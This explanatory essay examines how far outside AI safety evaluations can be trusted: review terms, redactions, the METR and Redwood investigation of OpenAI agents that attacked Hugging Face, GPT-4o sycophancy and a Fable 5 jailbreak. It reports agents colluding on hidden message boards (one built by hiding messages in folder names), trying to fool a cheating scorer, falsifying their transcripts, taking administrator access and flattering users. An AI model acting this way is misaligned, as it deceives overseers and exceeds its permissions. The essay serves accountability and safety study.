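The American and British AI safety institutes described similar limits in November 2024, when they published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary because they had worked in a limited time with finite resources. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Test names can also show a limit. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute labels two groups of tasks "simplified" self-replication and "simplified" AI research, so readers can see that success on them isn't the same as real self-replication or AI research.

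The British institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had a limit of another kind, since the institute couldn't verify the final safeguards.

Apollo Research went furthest in limiting its conclusions, declining to draw any about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR usually gives its best judgement along with the reasons to doubt it. A best judgement is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, as long as the doubts are reported with it. Apollo's approach is safer when a clean result would provide almost no information.

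The table compares several of these evaluations with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader assessment of AI agents inside four companies.

| Evaluation | Time | Access | Conclusion | Main stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR) | Two weeks | Queries, some visible reasoning, answers from OpenAI | Low risk from six more months of development | Assurances unverified, and the trend could break |
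| Claude Mythos 5 (METR) | Not stated | Queries, a little information from Anthropic | Probably can't reliably automate research projects of several weeks | Tests gave no upper bound |
| GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards (UK AISI) | Six hours to a jailbreak | A version from before release | A universal jailbreak exists | Final version not verified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | Not stated | Queries, visible reasoning, answers from OpenAI | Not far beyond the state of the art | No robust time horizon |
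| Frontier Risk Report (METR) | Four weeks | Best internal models with their reasoning, non-public information from four companies | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | Companies could redact information or withdraw silently |

The jailbreak is the firmest conclusion in the table and took the least time. One example was enough to establish it. The other conclusions all put some limit on what AI systems can do, and the evaluators needed information from developers to support them.

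### What wider access made possible

METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The report's assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

METR asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR presented this bound as its belief, as it later did with its conclusion about Sol, but for Sol it also had to say that its main measurement wasn't robust.

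The wider access helps support the bound. Whether an agent could keep a rogue deployment going depends partly on the company's security and monitoring, which someone testing a model through an ordinary account can't see. METR could also examine the companies' unreleased models instead of guessing how far they were ahead of the public ones, as it had to when it forecast OpenAI's progress from Codex-Max.

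The bound also applies only to four companies during four weeks, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Citing it in December as evidence about current agents would apply it well beyond the period it covers. It is limited to "highly robust" deployments, so it does not exclude ones that are moderately hard to shut down.

### Who could change the text

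METR tested Codex-Max and Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the reports. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check for confidential information rather than decide whether to approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

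Anthropic's terms for the September evaluations were somewhat different. METR wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR takes no payment for any of its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

METR gives practical reasons for accepting such terms. Developers will share more technical detail if they know it won't be published, and it is reasonable for them to check a text for trade secrets. Evaluators can also try new methods without first negotiating a formal oversight arrangement. The Codex-Max evaluation supports this argument, since METR could hardly have obtained answers about training and internal tools if the company had feared they would be published.

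The main danger is that a worrying evaluation might never appear. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, three of them alarming, and companies block two of the three. The public then sees eight reports, one of them alarming, and gets too favorable a picture even if every sentence in them is true. Nothing suggests that OpenAI blocked a METR report, but readers of an approved report can't rule out that others went unpublished. METR could freely publish the parts of its OpenAI evaluations that depended only on public access or information, so blocking a report would hide less about faults that anyone can reproduce after release.

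The Frontier Risk Report had better terms, since the companies couldn't veto it and received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. They could still redact non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company left before publication, though they know which four stayed.

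METR was unusually frank about how needing companies' goodwill affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and challenged relatively few redactions. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers can't assume it had no criticism of a company just because the report contains none.

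METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite these relationships. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of that earlier report. Seeing both versions lets a reviewer judge whether the public one is misleading, which outside readers can't do.

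More access can also mean that the public sees less of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

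Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version centres on the arguments METR was allowed to make, and that the case in the redacted material may be stronger. However, METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't assess that evidence and have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR had to trust OpenAI's assurances about Codex-Max.

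### How developers summarise the results

Most people will learn about an outside evaluation from the developer's own report on its model. In its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers and that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". This description of METR's testing was accurate, but it omitted that the tests had failed to provide an upper bound on the model's capability and were therefore also consistent with a considerably more capable model.

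Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses a similar phrase. Anthropic had determined that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. It described the findings of external testing as consistent with this determination. METR had said it wasn't trying to verify any specific threshold.

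Six weeks later, METR published its findings from the internal data. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's determination, because if the pace had doubled and AI accounted for three quarters of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.75 times its earlier level, just short of a doubling.

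But the estimate is close enough to make the earlier reassurance look weak. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

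METR published its short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but it had made the observations on 23 September, using queries and some information from Anthropic. By November it had learned much more. METR (2026) kept the September observations, dated them, and directed readers to a newer assessment for its broader view.

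## A six-day investigation inside OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises going through the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Their 91-page report recounts what they got wrong along the way, so a reader can see what each extra visit added.

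OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on an internal system and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed the incident two days later.

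### Three visits

The agreement with OpenAI provided for two days. The researchers arrived on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts to read and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and got another 200 or so transcripts. They received the full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries, late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was and had barely had time to look at the board.

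OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Such a search works well for collecting examples of agents attacking, but it can miss agents that organised others or worked on different ways to cheat. That makes it a poor way to learn what the agents were doing overall.

On 3 August, the researchers proposed a much wider set of data but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the quicker option, saying that the full set would take substantially more time to assemble, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up their questions.

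On that second visit, the researchers estimated when each action had happened. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, but agents often checked the time while working, for example by asking the computer for the date. The researchers used these known times to estimate the ones in between. To test the method, they hid one known time, predicted it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. However, the test over-represents stretches where the known times are close together, and the worst prediction was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the researchers' estimates were within a few minutes of them. The broad order of events is therefore reliable, but messages posted minutes apart may be in the wrong order.

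OpenAI invited them back again for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts. This time the selection was every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300.

The larger set changed how the researchers interpreted PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on the third visit, after four days on site, that it was an agent's name. One agent with that name had set up the board. A second, which had the same exercise and a bigger budget, took over its predecessor's notes and became one of the main organisers, sending about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

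They also discovered on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. This may be the report's most important finding for anyone who wants to use transcripts as evidence, and an inspection that stopped after four days would not have included it.

The six days on site were spread over a much longer process. The researchers wrote and revised drafts between visits, and OpenAI returned comments and redactions. The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

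### Tracing a hundred messages

The researchers used the message board as a second record to find out how many transcripts were missing. They picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. If the transcripts were complete, they would find every agent.

During the second visit, they drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The first sample was small, but it was enough to show that the set of transcripts was far from complete, since even six out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 68%.

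The researchers repeated the check on the third visit with the larger set and 100 new messages. An AI agent found the exact action that had written 93 of them. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. One message had no identifiable author. The rows of the table for these results add up to 101, so the researchers seem to have counted one message twice. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

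Those are fair best estimates, but a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Finding 99 authors out of 100 gives a 95% interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. Even if the search had found all 100, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% for the missing share. For the 93 exact matches, the interval runs from 86% to 97%. A second method suggested that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost when their computing environments reset, which agrees with the sample. However, this method first gave 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering the estimate.

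The check also measures a share of messages, regardless of their importance. Suppose a small group of agents outside the dataset had posted 50 messages planning something worse than the attack. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so a random sample of 100 messages would have about an 8% chance of including any of those 50. Agents that read the board without posting could not appear in the sample.

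The investigation also could not fully account for messages that agents exchanged outside the main board. Both OpenAI and the researchers found agents sharing files through other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the internal system. METR said this was consistent with its own understanding but that it hadn't looked into the matter carefully, so the figure relies largely on OpenAI's own account.

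Even so, the check contributed more to the report than any other piece of work. It showed that a dataset was missing about two thirds of the relevant activity, which gave OpenAI a specific gap to fill. Reviewers who receive records selected by a company could run the same kind of check whenever they can get a second record that the company didn't select in the same way.

### Findings, estimates and open possibilities

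The report's firmest conclusions are that certain behaviours occurred at least once. Agents that were meant to be isolated worked together, some of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, and some falsified entries in their transcripts. A person can confirm each of these by reading a few passages.

The estimates need more care, because most depend on how an AI classifier sorted the material.

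| What METR estimated | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 | Includes supporting work, such as looking for Hugging Face login details |
| Transcripts with falsified entries | At least 96, or 7% | The classifier missed some known cases |
| Agents with a clear interest in altering their transcripts | At least 20% | Looser criteria had given about 50% |
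| Agents that received work originating with the main organiser | 9 of 30 sampled | 95% interval of 15% to 49% |

The conclusion about motive is harder to classify. The researchers found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But the agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have simply submitted the flags. The usual account in July, including The Decoder's, had been that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

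This conclusion relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain what they did. It also has support that doesn't depend on that reasoning, since an agent that can already produce the answers has little reason to steal them. The researchers were probably right about the main motive, though METR also found some agents looking for solutions to particular exercises or for usable login details.

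METR used the phrase "cannot rule out" for several possibilities that are not equally likely. One is that models other than the two it identified accounted for a small part of the activity, which would change little. Another is that agents deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The researchers saw agents try this but saw no attempt succeed, and they thought the agents had little reason to do it. But OpenAI had said that agents gained administrator permissions on the machines behind the board by 19 July, and the researchers had no transcripts of that episode.

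The most troubling possibility is that some agents falsified their transcripts too well for anyone to notice. All the falsified entries that the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They argued that if agents had gone much further, the search should also have found some moderately serious cases. This is reasonable if the agents improved their methods step by step, but the argument is weakened because the first search for deception missed even the obvious cases.

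### AI analysts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one with three million tokens. The researchers therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI raised the researchers' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

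The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could absorb in the time available. The researchers had the agents search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read and use much of the final results for three of them, including the evasion of security checks. By that stage, a larger computing budget would mostly have produced more analysis that the researchers had no time to read.

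The analysis also contained mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expected that other errors remained, and thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it had found.

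Slanted summaries are harder to catch than missing data. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound harmless. The AI analyst that summarised the episode didn't make the deception clear. The researchers had a second analyst review the episode, but it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board. The researchers saw no sign that either analyst was lying.

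Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR's June tests had found it unusually prone to cheating. The researchers had no specific evidence that Sol had lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have noticed. They did see that Sol had a habit of taking the agents' side, which would be enough to distort the report even if Sol hadn't lied.

This matters more for some conclusions than for others. OpenAI could check the reconstructed times against its own records, and people read the quoted passages themselves. The general picture of the agents, including how well they cooperated and how willing they were to deceive, is much more vulnerable because Sol chose most of the passages that people read. The researchers feared that Sol's choices made the agents look too innocent and their teamwork look too impressive.

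A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts. The researchers could also have added a few transcripts with known acts of deception to measure how many the analysts caught. Either check would have taken some of the six days. METR defends its method by saying that nobody could have done a similar investigation in that time without AI, which is plainly true. It also told readers to trust the results less than those of a simpler case that people could examine by hand.

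### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the exercise itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions in a proposal METR had published in July for investigating such incidents. Three topics from that proposal were missing: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope.

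OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. But nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The researchers saw one transcript from before OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between.

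OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, shows what these limits excluded. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May, and the research model behind most of the attack had trained while a board for such notes existed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised board during an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The outside researchers couldn't examine where the agents got the habit or why people who saw it didn't act, both of which someone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know. There was at least one more case, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters broke the story, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

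The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims wasn't part of their task, so their work doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of May and June. The two reports differ on some details even for the dates they both cover. METR reports that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. The figures may be compatible, but the researchers had no chance to reconcile them.

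They also couldn't use the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers had no access either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside could rerun the exercise with one thing changed. OpenAI had asked whether ExploitGym contributed, and METR answered that impossible exercises drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The lack of a rerun weakens that answer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure consistent with it, that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. To see how much the impossible exercises mattered, someone would have to give the same model only solvable ones and count how often it still cheated.

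The exact instructions would also help, since Vaid found in experiments that adding one sentence could greatly change how often agents cheat. METR described the instructions in general terms, and Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report except the general scope and terms of their work. Almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could redact nearly everything they had learned. It cited intellectual property when it removed details of how it had trained the research model and how large the agents' budgets were. It also limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the published report paraphrases some of the rest.

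The researchers were able to publish a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is valuable because readers of a redacted report normally can't tell whether the missing parts matter. But the researchers also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

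Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison is sound on secrecy, but regulators in those industries can compel access, and Platformer noted that no rule required OpenAI to make this level of detail public. If the three researchers had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only the company's account.

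METR called the arrangement "an excellent precedent" and stressed that OpenAI had been forthcoming. The record partly supports this. OpenAI twice extended an inspection it could have ended after two days, and the extra data led to more embarrassing findings, including the falsified transcripts. OpenAI said the assessment had informed its own analysis and that it had also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and said it was separately reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and testing.

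The researchers took no fee and reached their own conclusions, but they weren't independent in their choice of questions or their access to evidence, and they needed OpenAI's goodwill for every extra day. OpenAI allowed a second and third visit, but a company with more to hide could have refused them, and the report would then have rested on 285 transcripts that the company had picked. Two months later, METR reported on a three-week trial of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, in which METR and Redwood tested one of the excluded subjects.

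## What came to light after reviews had ended

Once a company releases a model, the public uses it for far more hours than any team of reviewers could, and runs into faults that the reviewers missed, played down or never looked for. Each case gives some idea of whether more time, more access or a different question would have changed the reviewers' conclusion.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought something was off

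On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

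OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the internal review that the update had passed, though not how long it took. Staff ran sets of test questions and safety tests, and experienced model designers chatted with the model. A small number of users then tried it in a live comparison. The test results looked good and the users liked the update, but some designers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

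More days of the same tests would probably not have helped. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The update had added a training reward for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, and the live comparison also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the comparison. Ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of approval, but not the reason for it. A different test, such as whether the model still disagreed with people who were wrong, could have exposed the fault.

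The designers had noticed something with the time and access they already had, so the hard part was deciding what to do about a vague worry. That decision looks easy only in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 23%. That would hardly be enough to cancel a launch, but it would easily justify spending a few more days investigating what bothers them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour even when the metrics look good.

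### The report on shortened testing

Earlier that April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person who knew about the GPT-4 work as saying that testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. Neither article identifies those capabilities.

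If such a search takes two months on average, and discoveries come at a constant rate, a five-day test at the same pace would have succeeded about 8% of the time. But that first search probably included work that testers only have to do once. After they know which ability to look for and have built a test for it, they can run that test on the next model in hours. So the GPT-4 case is better evidence about how long it takes to find a new kind of danger than about how long it takes to check for a familiar one.

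OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and could therefore work faster. This is a good answer for dangers that already have a test, but a weaker one for dangers nobody has thought of, at least with the automated tests of early 2025, which mostly repeated what people had designed. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

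The newspaper's sources had two other complaints that a longer schedule wouldn't necessarily have fixed. They said OpenAI tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that it then continued to develop. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. The sources also said OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to see how much they could help with something like a biological weapon. OpenAI pointed out that no standard requires such fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

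The Financial Times published its story before o3 came out, so the story couldn't show that the shorter tests had missed anything in that model. Its sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. Still, the GPT-4 account is a rare case of someone saying how far into a long review an important finding came.

### A reassuring sign in June, an attack in July

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. METR took OpenAI's openness about Sol's cheating as a sign that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of models, sharing the results, and not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A few weeks later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't realise for a week.

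In fairness to METR, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that wasn't part of the June evaluation. METR had focused on Sol's abilities and had warned that pre-release testing can't validate a company's monitoring. Its description of Sol also held up. The incidents OpenAI had shared by June included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In July, agents on a shared message board, some of them running on Sol, worked together on ways to conceal their cheating.

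METR's inference about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour did less well. The timeline from OpenAI helps explain why.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents were still using such a board a month later |
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network during a hacking test | Staff traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
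| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a shared software server | OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to the server | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's monitoring picked up open misbehaviour, much as METR would have expected. But staff didn't recognise how serious it was, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see what it meant. METR's argument was about whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour, and METR had little evidence about what OpenAI would do after noticing it. Some of METR's evidence came from monitoring of models in internal use, whereas the July agents were running in a research environment built for training and tests.

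Another month of giving Sol coding tasks would not have revealed any of this. Records from the research environment might have, because agents had been leaving one another notes there since mid-May. Interviews might have helped too. Two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to warn them about weak security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. A reviewer could have learned a lot in an afternoon by asking staff what they had done about their last few alerts.

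OpenAI's own tests of Sol had also given some warning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, on coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to about once in 400 tasks. OpenAI described the absolute number as low. It is fairly low for one programmer, but it means about 50 such actions for a company that starts 20,000 agents at once, and a single agent that sets up a message board can draw in hundreds of others. The rate in July was probably much higher, because the agents had fewer safeguards and many had impossible tasks.

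### Three days after a release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* repeats a forecast made at launch that someone would probably find one eventually and that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable.

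On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone until 1 July. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before.

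The reviewers had reported that they found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's method wasn't one. But anyone who took this to mean that nobody could get around the safeguards would have been proved wrong within three days. Amazon's request was so simple that thousands more hours of searching for a universal method seem irrelevant. The reviewers would probably have found it by asking a narrower question, such as whether any ordinary-looking request gets the model to write exploit code.

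Anthropic and the government mainly disagreed about how much the finding mattered. The pre-release conclusion didn't help settle this, because it didn't cover what an attacker could do with a narrow jailbreak that they couldn't do with other models. Reviewers could have found out by also sending a few weaker models the requests that got through. Anthropic did this only after the directive, when it had a strong interest in the answer. It did involve outsiders, though, and reports that the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

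Some reports of broken safeguards turn out to be weaker than they appear. One researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and found that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

### Conclusions that held up

The testers' actual conclusion about Fable 5 held up longer. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, which published its test results a month later, didn't find one either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers broke two rival models under the same conditions for less than $300 each, so their failure with Fable 5 can't simply mean that they were bad at finding jailbreaks.

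In May 2026, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. That conclusion also held up fairly well. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July attack involved the same kinds of behaviour on a much larger scale.

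The attack is only a rough test of METR's limit on robustness, because OpenAI had started the agents, though it hadn't approved what they went on to do. Once OpenAI's responders understood the problem, they needed only hours to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas used for messages, which fits METR's conclusion. But on 19 July, agents running on another internal model had found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This was a step toward the greater robustness that METR had expected rogue deployments to develop in the months after its assessment.

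A finding of a specific fault can remain true after a company replaces the model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. An hour of trying known attacks would have been enough to discover this weakness.

### How conclusions expire

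A conclusion about a model can stop being true when the company changes the model. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It had expected the April update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Each change in that update had looked beneficial when tested on its own, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the sycophancy. An outside review in March would therefore have been weak evidence about sycophancy in the model people were using by the end of April.

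Even a small risk per update adds up. Suppose a review leaves a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault, and each later update has a 5% chance of introducing one. If nobody finds and repairs any faults, the chance that the model has at least one after five updates is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Changes to safeguards can make an unfavorable finding out of date too. Within three weeks of Amazon's report becoming an issue, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, so a measurement of how often the old version refused ordinary users no longer applies. FAR.AI published its results after this change, but the June testers had examined an earlier set of safeguards, so the results support the testers' conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

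Known jailbreaks stop working at different rates. Before the suspension, 0DIN got 11 jailbreaks from its existing catalogue to work on Fable 5, whereas 91 from that catalogue had worked on Claude Opus 4.8. The old findings had lost much of their value by then, but the new model had not made all of them obsolete.

A conclusion can also become outdated while the system stays the same. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used to take over its software server, and removed a shared login from new research work. A reviewer who tested the repaired server on 7 July might truthfully have reported that the old routes were closed. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board by hiding their messages in folder names, and they soon found another way onto the internet. Outside attackers also develop new methods, such as the automated attack from February 2026 that CNAS cites.

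The importance of a finding depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that takes this into account. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high score. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

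### Why these cases can't give a miss rate

The cases that have become public don't show how often short reviews miss a serious fault, because nobody knows what share of the misses, or of the successes, they represent.

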